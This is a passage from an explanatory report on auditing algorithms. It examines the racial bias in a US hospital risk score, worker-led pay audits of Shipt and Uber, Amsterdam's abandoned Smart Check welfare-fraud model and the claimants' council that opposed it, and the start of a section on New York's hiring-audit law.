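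Users also have blind spots. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) reports on workshops in which people audited search engines. They identified harms by relating the results to their own lives, but they became less critical of one ranking model after it performed well enough to earn their trust. The paper concludes that audits by users should supplement expert audits rather than replace them.

Papers on user-led auditing often say that experts miss problems that users find quickly, and many cite Shen and colleagues for this. The cited cases show that this happens, but not how often, or whether the same number of experts would have done worse. No published study appears to compare the two groups directly.

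Such a study would give equal numbers of affected users and professional auditors the same system, access and time. It would count the real problems that only one group found, and the false alarms, which existing studies rarely measure. It should include some systems already in use, because a laboratory test would not let users notice problems in daily life.

Deciding which problems are genuine would be the hard part. Professional auditors might dismiss the pineapple puzzle as a matter of taste, while users might not care that a model chooses white men over Black men 52% of the time. Researchers could ask both groups to judge every report without knowing who wrote it, and publish each group's judgments separately.

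## Hospital patients and gig workers: errors visible only in pooled records

Twitter users could check how the company's software cropped photos by posting one, but patients had no comparable way to check an algorithm that large US health systems used to choose who got extra care. It gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients, and researchers discovered this only by comparing the records of nearly 50,000 people. No patient could have noticed the disparity alone, so this case is one of the best arguments for technical auditors. But gig workers have since found hidden patterns by pooling their own records, with researchers' help.

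### A score that predicted spending

The algorithm was designed to find patients for care-management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, call it typical of tools that, by industry estimates, health systems apply to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The algorithm calculated a risk score from a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those who scored above the 55th.

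The researchers got their data from the hospital and had no contact with the algorithm's manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. They included each patient's score, the information used to calculate it, and the patient's later health and costs. The researchers also knew what the developers had trained the algorithm to predict, which outside auditors often have to guess.

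The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. If the score measured medical need, the two groups should have been about equally sick. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

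The gap arose because the developers had trained the algorithm to predict medical spending. On average, Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, childcare, discrimination and distrust of the health system.

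Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would each cost $8,000 a year. A perfect predictor of spending would give them the same score, although the Black patient is sicker.

### Why an accuracy check would have passed it

An auditor who used spending as the reference label would have found almost no racial bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

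Obermeyer and colleagues judged the algorithm by patients' health because its stated goal was to identify people with complex health needs, so the manufacturer could hardly object that they had imposed an outside standard. Predicting cost made some sense because the programmes were partly meant to save money. But a programme that prevents emergencies can save money only on avoidable care, so total spending was a questionable target even for that purpose.

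### From 17.7% to 46.5%

The study's best-known result, which comes from a simulation, is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers compared a white patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it, and swapped them if the white patient was healthier. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy.

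The simulation shows how large the gap was, but a hospital couldn't simply adopt the procedure, which selects patients by race and by health problems that the algorithm is supposed to predict. Ragnedda and Ruiu present 46.5% as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The researchers tested that separately, and the effect was smaller. They trained new models on the same kinds of information, changing only the label:

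| What the model learned to predict | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of patients who were Black. The model trained on chronic conditions was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones, so either model could look better depending on the label used to judge it.

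When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on its own data from almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to develop this into a better product together, with the researchers working unpaid.

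### Why patients and doctors didn't notice

A patient whom the algorithm ranked too low experienced nothing unusual, because she just wasn't invited to a programme she might never have heard of. Even if she had learned her score, she would have needed to know the scores and illnesses of many other patients to see that it was too low.

People are much more likely to notice a loss. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm in Arkansas that cut people's home care hours under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Recipients knew how many hours they had received before, and one wrote to the state asking it to turn the algorithm off. Nobody at the state could explain the cut. The state abandoned the algorithm three years later, after a court invalidated it.

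The hospital's doctors had more information than their patients, but they barely corrected the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random from patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues say doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

Patients could still have helped earlier. Some would have known from experience that being ill doesn't guarantee treatment, and might have objected to using spending as a measure of need. Researchers had known about the spending gap for at least two decades. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that affected communities should be able to influence a system's objective before anyone deploys it. Patients could have warned the developers that bias was likely, but measuring it would have taken thousands of records.

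### Shipt workers pool their screenshots

Shipt is a US grocery delivery company owned by the retailer Target. It used to pay its workers $5 an order plus 7.5% of the order's value, so a $50 order paid $8.75 before tips. In early 2020 it began switching to an unpublished formula, which workers call V2. A worker could calculate what the old formula would have paid her, but couldn't tell whether other people were losing money too.

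Workers started sending organisers screenshots of their pay, which the organisers copied into a spreadsheet by hand. Coworker.org, a non-profit that supports workers, then brought in Dan Calacci, a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes the resulting tool. Workers texted their screenshots, and a program read and stored the figures. After at least ten orders, a worker could ask how much the old formula would have paid for the same work. The organisers preferred text messages to a website because many workers don't own a computer. The organisers asked workers about their concerns, then agreed on five research questions with the researchers.

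By October 2020 the tool had received 5,684 orders from 201 workers. The researchers removed workers with fewer than ten orders, along with records the program had probably misread, which left 5,271 orders from 140 workers. They compared the actual pay for each order with what the old formula would have paid, and classified the order as V2 if the amounts differed.

V2 raised pay by an average of $0.57 an order, but about 41% of workers earned less than they would have under the old formula, and half of those earned at least 10% less. The same people tended to earn less week after week, so the losses weren't just random variation. The researchers found no link between the losses and the state a worker lived in, and had almost no other information about workers that could explain the pattern.

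Misread payments could have exaggerated the losses. The program sometimes read $16 as $6, for example, which would look like a large pay cut under V2. But the researchers had excluded orders in which the base pay and tip didn't add up to the total, so probably few such mistakes remained.

They also estimated that 35% of shifts paid less than the state's minimum wage before tips. This is weaker evidence, because they counted all the time between a worker's first and last deliveries of the day, including any breaks or work for other companies.

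### Shipt's reply

According to Coworker.org's *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020), Shipt said average base pay had remained "consistent overall" and was slightly higher in some markets. In Gizmodo's *Shipt's 'Effort-Based' Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows*, a spokesperson said V2 better reflected the effort an order took, including driving time and the number of products.

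The first claim is compatible with the audit. If six workers gain $3 an order and four lose $2, average pay rises by $1 even though 40% of workers earn less. Drew Ambrogi, a Coworker.org campaigner, told Gizmodo that this isn't a pay rise. Shipt couldn't answer that objection with its averages, because they didn't show how many people lost money.

Shipt's claim about effort is harder to assess. If some workers usually took easy orders, a formula that paid for effort would likely pay them less every week. Coworker.org argued that if V2 were simply bad at estimating effort, the losses would be spread evenly. But some workers could lose pay consistently either because V2 underestimated their effort or because their orders were easier. The audit didn't measure effort, so it could establish that V2 cut some workers' pay but not that V2 failed by Shipt's own standard.

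Coworker.org published the results two weeks after Shipt had finished introducing V2. Workers planned a three-day stoppage and demanded the old formula back. They could cite the audit as evidence, but it did not oblige Shipt to comply.

### Uber drivers request their data

Under UK and EU data protection law, people can obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them by making a subject access request. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used data that 258 UK Uber drivers had obtained this way to study more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

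The drivers had authorised Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, to make the requests for them. Uber typically returned 40 to 45 files per driver. The researchers spent days at a time in the organisation's office working out what the files meant, and built a tool for its staff to process them. They also showed early charts to 15 drivers and asked what they wanted to know. One driver said he had asked a passenger about the fare and learned that she had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32. Others complained that they were spending more time waiting for work.

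Uber had previously taken a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. Under "dynamic pricing", which it introduced in London in early 2023, the passenger's price and the driver's pay can vary separately. Uber stopped showing fares in drivers' weekly reports and banned drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. But the fares were still in the files Uber had to hand over. The files didn't link fares to payments, so the researchers matched them by time.

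To calculate hourly pay, they had to decide which hours counted as work. An employment tribunal had ruled that a driver is working whenever they are logged in and available, and the UK Supreme Court upheld this in 2021. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one. The researchers calculated pay both ways, adjusting for inflation but not for drivers' costs:

| Definition of working time | Hourly pay in the year before dynamic pricing | Hourly pay in the year after |
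|---|---|---|
| The tribunal's | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Uber's | £37.01 | £35.91 |

Pay fell by 14% under the tribunal's definition and 3% under Uber's. Most of the difference comes from unpaid waiting. Whether to count that time is a normative question that the data can't settle, but a court had already ruled on it, so the researchers had good reason to emphasise the larger fall.

### An unchanged average

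Uber's mean share per trip remained 25%, but its median share rose to 29%. The University of Oxford (2025) announced that the commission had risen from around 25% to 29%, which is true of the median but not the mean. On some trips Uber took more than half the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

Uber also tended to take a larger share of higher fares. If it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share per trip is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 passengers paid, or 34%. Binns and colleagues found that what Uber kept after paying the driver rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour a driver spent on trips. Some of that increase may be inflation, since they adjusted the pay figures for it but don't mention doing so here.

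Among the 114 drivers with records covering the years before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Pay also became harder to predict at first. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay very badly, but one trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well. Drivers may therefore be able to learn the new system, although the model had far more trips to learn from than any driver does.

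Uber told the BBC that it did "not recognise the figures" and that some claims were "totally false" (*Uber fares up despite driver income decline*). It said its average share across the week had been stable for several years, which fits the mean in the study. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) quotes the company as saying that UK drivers earned over £1 billion between January and March 2025, more than in the same period a year earlier. This is also consistent with the study, because total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer hours.

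Some of the claims against Uber also go beyond the evidence. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay from the effects of changes in passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers. Yet the OECD's *Uber's AI Pricing Algorithm Increases Fares and Cuts Driver Pay, Studies Find* (2025) says that the algorithm "directly led" to lower earnings. TaxiPoint reports an estimate by Worker Info Exchange that UK drivers lost $1.6 billion in a year. The estimate assumes that Uber's commission in the UK rose from 20% to 30%, as it did globally, but the audit found that the UK average stayed at 25%.

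In September 2026 a related organisation, Worker Info Exchange International, brought a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam for drivers in seven countries. A court could order a remedy, which the researchers could not. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports the organisation's claim that affected UK drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. The organisation also accuses Uber of breaking privacy law, according to *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm* (Booth, 2026).

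### Who controlled each audit

Specialists did the statistics in all three cases, but they had different amounts of control over the rest:

| | Hospital algorithm | Shipt | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the questions | Researchers | Organisers and researchers, after consulting workers | Drivers, organisers and researchers |
| Where the records came from | A hospital using the algorithm | Workers' screenshots | Uber, at the drivers' request |
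| Who held the pooled records | Researchers | Researchers, with summaries for organisers | Worker Info Exchange, with pseudonymised copies for researchers |
| Who analysed them | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |

Technical skill was therefore essential, but the specialists didn't need to choose the questions or own the data. A patients' group with a good statistician could in principle have found the hospital bias if it had the scores and medical histories of enough Black and white patients. The hospital already had these in one place. Calacci and Pentland consider their project's dependence on researchers a major weakness, because organisers couldn't run a similar audit by themselves.

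Each way of collecting records has gaps. Screenshots contain only what the app shows, and workers can choose which ones to send. A subject access request should return a driver's full history, but the company decides how to organise it. Between February 2022 and February 2023, the field for the passenger's fare in Uber's files no longer showed that fare, so the researchers couldn't calculate Uber's share of fares for that year. Worker Info Exchange often had to complain to regulators or use lawyers to get a response. EU law gives researchers a separate route to data from the largest online platforms, but it doesn't replace workers' rights to their own records.

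### Who volunteers their records

People who think a company has cheated them have more reason to donate their data. Suppose Shipt's new formula cut pay for 20% of its workers, and 3% of those workers sent screenshots, compared with 1% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 workers, six with pay cuts and eight others would take part. Workers with pay cuts would make up 43% of the sample, close to what the audit found, but only 20% of the workforce.

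The Shipt researchers partly addressed this problem by comparing each order's pay with what the old formula would have paid, so a worker who had always received small orders wouldn't appear to have lost pay because of V2. But this comparison can't correct for who chose to take part, and the organisers had recruited people through worker forums for what they openly described as an organising effort. Calacci and Pentland limit their firm conclusions to the workers they studied, a tiny fraction of Shipt's workforce of about 200,000.

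Binns and colleagues compared the age and gender of the drivers in their sample with figures from other sources. In their sample, 58% of drivers were under 40, compared with 52% in a 2019 study that used Uber's records and 32% in London's figures for all private-hire drivers. They describe their sample as slightly younger, which is fair relative to the 2019 study, but it is much younger than London's private-hire drivers as a whole. Matching ages wouldn't solve the main problem, because among drivers of the same age, discontented ones are still more likely to volunteer.

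Following the same 114 drivers over time helps more, because it removes the effect of permanent differences between drivers. But the researchers received all the files they used after dynamic pricing had begun, when drivers whose pay had just fallen had a particular reason to request their data. This could exaggerate the share who lost out. The 114 would not include drivers who quit because their pay had fallen too far, which could understate that share.

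Even an unrepresentative sample can show that Uber took more than half the fare on some trips, or that Shipt cut some workers' pay while the average rose, but it can't reliably show what share of all workers lost money. The hospital study didn't depend on volunteers. It covered only one hospital, but the manufacturer confirmed its result on national data. Uber could likewise repeat the drivers' analysis for all of its roughly 100,000 UK drivers, but its replies to the BBC and TaxiPoint gave only totals and averages.

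## Amsterdam's welfare algorithm: experts tested for bias while claimants rejected the aim

Amsterdam was much more open than Uber, whose drivers had to request their own files and then work out what they meant. In January 2023, journalists asked for the code and documents behind Smart Check, Amsterdam's new algorithm for picking out welfare applications to investigate, and the city handed them over at once. The city had tested the algorithm for bias and corrected much of what it found. It had also consulted a council of claimants and their representatives, who told it to stop. It went ahead with a live pilot anyway, then dropped the project in November 2023.

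The journalists worked for Lighthouse Reports (a non-profit newsroom), MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their joint investigation also appeared as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the technical tests.

### What a flag meant

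In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to the investigations department. Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening. It used records of an applicant's address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, according to *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government algorithms.

The model used 15 inputs. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that might stand in for ethnicity. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that largely adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff could see what had raised a score. If the score was above 0.56, the model labelled the application worth investigating.

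When an application was flagged, one investigator checked whether it really needed investigating, a second carried out the investigation, and somebody in another department made the final decision. A flag alone therefore didn't lead to rejection, but the investigation was a burden. Investigators could ask for bank statements, summon people to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and applicants might wait longer for money they needed. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told the reporters that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, and that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

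The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, with the city's conclusions as the labels. These were a more direct target than the medical spending that the hospital algorithm predicted, but they didn't measure fraud exactly, because an honest paperwork mistake could also make an application worth investigating. The city admitted that its staff interpreted the label subjectively. If staff had been quicker to find fault with migrants' applications, the model would have learned that those applications had more faults.

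### Which wrongful flags to count

The city had to define equal treatment before it could test for bias. The table shows Lighthouse Reports' findings for the original model, scaled to 1,000 applicants per group.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 530 | 346 |
| People wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
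| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 43.9% | 25.9% |

These figures imply that roughly half the applications deserved investigation, far more than among ordinary applicants, so they are useful mainly for comparing the two groups. The model flagged non-Dutch people more often, which is the kind of gap that the impact ratio in New York's hiring law measures. It also wrongly flagged more of them. But it was more likely to be wrong when it flagged a Dutch person, so someone who looked only at that measure would conclude that the model was biased against the Dutch.

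The city chose to equalise the false positive share. It argued that a needless investigation is a harm that each group should bear equally, and it saw the share of flags that are wrong as more a measure of the model's efficiency. The choice is reasonable for a system whose main danger is bothering people who have done nothing wrong. The false positive share is also practical, because the city can calculate it by investigating only the flagged applications. To calculate a false positive rate, the city would also need to know how many unflagged applications were in order.

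But equal false positive shares can still leave people unequally treated. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants. In group A, 100 applications deserve investigation, and in group B, 300 do. The model catches 60% of these in both groups and wrongly flags 45 people in each, so it passes the city's test exactly. The other measures still differ:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive share | 45 of 1,000 (4.5%) | 45 of 1,000 (4.5%) |
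| False positive rate | 45 of 900 (5.0%) | 45 of 700 (6.4%) |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 45 of 105 (43%) | 45 of 225 (20%) |

Applicants in group B who have done nothing wrong are more likely to face an investigation than their counterparts in group A, even though investigations of group A applicants are more than twice as likely to find no wrongdoing.

When groups really do differ in the share of people with something to investigate, no model with false positives can close all the gaps between them. If it flags the same share of each group, and the same share of those flags is wrong, it wrongly flags the same number of people per 1,000 in each group. The false positive rate is the share of people with nothing to investigate who are flagged, so it is higher in the group with proportionally fewer such people. A more accurate model can still shrink several gaps at once, so Lighthouse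 Reports slightly overstates the problem when it says that reducing one gap is mathematically guaranteed to widen another.

### Reweighting old investigations

The city ran its first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff then re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

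The model had no information about nationality, so it must have picked up the difference through other inputs. The city tried to correct this by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others while the model learned. It gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases hadn't, and less weight to everyone else.

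A common way to set the weights is to ask how many cases of each kind there would be if nationality and outcome were unrelated, then divide by the actual number. Suppose 51% of 1,000 past cases deserved investigation, but the figure was 45% for the 600 Western applicants and 60% for the 400 others:

| Past cases | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, deserved investigation | 270 | 306 | 1.13 |
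| Western, did not | 330 | 294 | 0.89 |
| Non-Western, deserved investigation | 240 | 204 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, did not | 160 | 196 | 1.23 |

In the weighted data, 51% of each group deserved investigation, so an input that stands in for nationality is much less useful to the model. But the weighting doesn't show why the groups originally differed. It helps undo the bias if investigators had been too hard on non-Western applicants, but it trains the model on false rates if the difference was real.

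When the city tested the reweighted model on the same applications, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and that gap grew too. The city hadn't checked whether the model treated parents differently, and Lighthouse Reports found the disparity in its own analysis.

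Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that equal treatment of migrants as a whole doesn't guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular postcode. An auditor could test those groups too, but the smaller the group, the harder it is to distinguish real differences from chance.

### The pilot

The city considered the results good enough to try Smart Check on real applicants. In internal tests it had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Between spring and late summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias didn't disappear as the earlier test had suggested it would:

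| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | More wrongful flags for Dutch people | More for women |
| First model, 2022 | 30% more for non-Dutch people | 14% more for men |
| Reweighted model, tested on the same applications | About equal | Still more for men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot in 2023 | More for Dutch people | 22% more for women |

The main practical benefit the city wanted from the pilot was fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a problem. According to Lighthouse Reports, the pilot mostly led to more investigations, and the share that found a problem barely changed.

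The threshold was probably one cause. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. A model trained on such cases will greatly overestimate problems among ordinary applicants. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold above 0.56, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

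Some of the gap may have been due to chance. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women, or about 22% more women than men. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 15% of the time. The same percentage gap would be less likely to occur by chance if there were more wrongful flags.

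The city's own case study, on Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The first two claims are hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' findings, because more investigations with the same success rate would mean more false positives. Lighthouse Reports' account is better supported, because it published its data and code while the case study gives no figures. The bias results may still have been inconclusive, given how few people were in the pilot.

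All these numbers, including the ones for caseworkers, are uncertain for a more basic reason, which is that city staff decided which flags had been wrong. Testing Wikipedia's models against past reverts has the same weakness. If staff were quicker to find problems in migrants' files, they would have recorded fewer of the flags on migrants as wrong, and the process would have looked biased against Dutch people.

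The auditors also had to rely on the city for the calculations. European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests and city officials ran them on the real data, returning only totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it knows of no earlier arrangement of this kind. The city could have sent back false numbers, though the journalists saw no sign of that and the results largely matched internal reports. However, the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

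### The Participation Council says no

The city consulted several other bodies while it built Smart Check. The Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved it, but the Participation Council, which represented people on welfare, did not.

Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the city regulation that set up the council, limited it to 15 members. At least a third of the seats were for claimants in a personal capacity. The rest were for candidates from organisations that represented claimants, including trade unions, with no more than one seat each. The council nominated members and the city's executive appointed them. The members had a recognised role, though 15 people can't speak for all of the roughly 35,000 Amsterdammers on welfare. Many had long experience of the system. One, Anke van der Vliet, had campaigned for women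 on welfare since the late 1970s.

The council could advise the city on any welfare policy, whether or not the city had asked. The executive had to consider its advice explicitly but didn't have to follow it. The council had to answer requests for advice within four weeks, a deadline that could be extended once by another four weeks.

City staff started designing Smart Check in 2019 and first presented it to the council in the autumn of 2021. Two more meetings failed to win the members over. In March 2022, two months before the city found that its first model was biased against migrants, the council advised it to stop. It gave three main reasons:

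- Some of the inputs were discriminatory. The council objected in particular to treating a person's age as a sign of possible fraud.
- The city would be processing a great deal of personal data to find a small number of irregularities. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3% and called the use of an algorithm "disproportionate".
- The city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control.

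The city acted on the first objection by removing age and other variables that might introduce bias, and by reducing the total number of inputs. The other two objections weren't about errors, so better predictions couldn't resolve them. If 30 of every 1,000 applications are fraudulent, as the council's figure implies, a perfect model would flag only those 30 and would pass any reasonable test for bias. It would still have scored the other 970 people as possible suspects, and the council thought the city had no good reason to do that.

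Evidence is somewhat relevant to whether the intrusion was proportionate. If Smart Check had spared thousands of people an investigation, the council might have had to reconsider whether the intrusion was worth it. But the city mainly measured whether the model treated groups equally, and equal treatment doesn't establish that the intrusion was justified.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the full council would never have supported the project and told the reporters there was "too much emotion in that group". Its members had reasons to be afraid. The national government had resigned in 2021 after authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, in a scandal that involved a risk-profiling algorithm. But the council also made arguments, and the city accepted one of them.

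Some people who weren't claimants shared its view. De Zwart agreed that the project was wrong in principle, and objected to judging people's future behaviour from data about the past. Amnesty International wants a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government. It has called on public bodies to stop using them in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that audits systems for government ministries, would allow profiling of welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions and without using characteristics such as gender.

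A better appeals process also seems unlikely to have satisfied most claimants. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it.

### The case for Smart Check

Amsterdam has to check whether applicants are entitled to welfare, and it can't opt out of national rules that its own officials consider too punitive. It therefore needs a way to select applications for closer review. Until 2007 the city avoided selection by visiting every applicant at home, which spread the burden equally but intruded on far more people. Officials hoped that Smart Check would lead to fewer investigations and keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection, by catching mistakes before the city paid out money it would later demand back. They projected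 savings of €2.4 million a year.

The existing process was not clearly fairer than Smart Check. By the city's own measure, caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch people more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that ending the project also meant choosing to return to that process. Most of de Zwart's worries about hidden bias against small groups also apply to caseworkers, and nobody can check for that bias by rerunning their decisions on last year's applications, as one can with an algorithm.

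This is a good reply to anyone who opposes Smart Check because it might be biased, but a weaker one to the Participation Council, which had never defended the caseworkers. When the reporters asked van der Vliet about discrimination in the existing system, she said the council had always called it discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the cost of living, the endless paperwork and the distrust claimants felt from officials. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

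Those may be better uses of the money, but the city would still have to choose which applications to check next week. The council would have made a stronger case if it had also said how to choose them.

In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the elected city council, the city official responsible for welfare, Rutger Groot Wassink, described plans to add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. If investigators look only at suspicious files, they never learn how many problems they would have found in the others. A random sample would show this, and comparing it with the files caseworkers picked would give the city a better idea of whom they suspect unfairly. The comparison would still depend on investigators judging each case without bias. By the time the joint investigation appeared in June 2025, the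 city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

### Why the project ended

In late November 2023, Groot Wassink told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said that it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city had required that Smart Check not discriminate, and after the pilot de Koning couldn't say definitely that it didn't. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

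That reason came from the bias tests. The Participation Council had given its advice 20 months earlier, but the city continued to develop the model and then used it on real applicants. Even after the pilot's results, De Koning and others on the team wanted about another year to improve the model. If the pilot had shown equal treatment and fewer investigations, the city would probably have kept Smart Check, even though the council's objections to profiling and to the use of personal data would have been just as strong.

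Claimants' objections had their clearest effect on the model's inputs, but the Participation Council may also have had some indirect influence on the decision to end the project. De Zwart, who shared much of the council's view, recommended ending it in early November 2023, only weeks before the announcement. He argued that the risk of automating unequal treatment was unavoidable and that the city hadn't shown the algorithm was useful enough to justify it. According to the case study on Openresearch.amsterdam, the elected councillors' concerns also reflected those of the Participation Council. But the councillors agreed to the decision in April 2024, almost five months after Groot Wassink had made it, so their concerns aren't good evidence that claimants' objections caused it.

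The councillors had little say earlier on. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said they learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and that the city was informing them rather than asking for a vote. This supports the Participation Council's complaint about democratic control. An elected body could have decided whether the city should profile applicants at all before staff spent years working out how to do it fairly.

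In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) says that an evaluation had found the Participation Council wasn't functioning properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. For the next year, the city consulted claimants' organisations without a formal council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) then created a smaller advisory council of six to twelve people, which also has no veto. Former members of the Participation Council can't join, which the city says is to give other people a turn. In October 2025, Gemeente Amsterdam's *wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) opened the new council to people who aren't claimants but have relevant experience or expertise, while aiming to keep at least six places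 for claimants and their representatives.

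## New York's hiring law: auditors chosen and paid by the audited

Amsterdam tested Smart Check for bias to meet a condition it had set itself. In New York City, the law requires some employers to commission such a test. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from screening people with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Enforcement began in July 2023. The employer or the tool's vendor chooses the auditor and normally pays for the audit.

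### Which tools and which auditors

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to give a candidate a score, classification or recommendation, but only if the software will "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's narrow definition of that phrase, the employer must rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. An employer that gives equal weight to a software score and an interview can therefore fall outside the law.

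The auditor must be capable of impartial judgment and can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either, though the audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest. *Hearing Transcript Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), records a speaker at a public hearing asking the city to accept companies' internal experts as auditors because they know the systems better. The final rules don't allow this, but they don't require auditors to have any particular qualification, and DCWP, which enforces the law, keeps no list of approved auditors.

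Auditors also have a lot of freedom in how they work. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether to test the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it, or how the auditor should get access to the algorithm.

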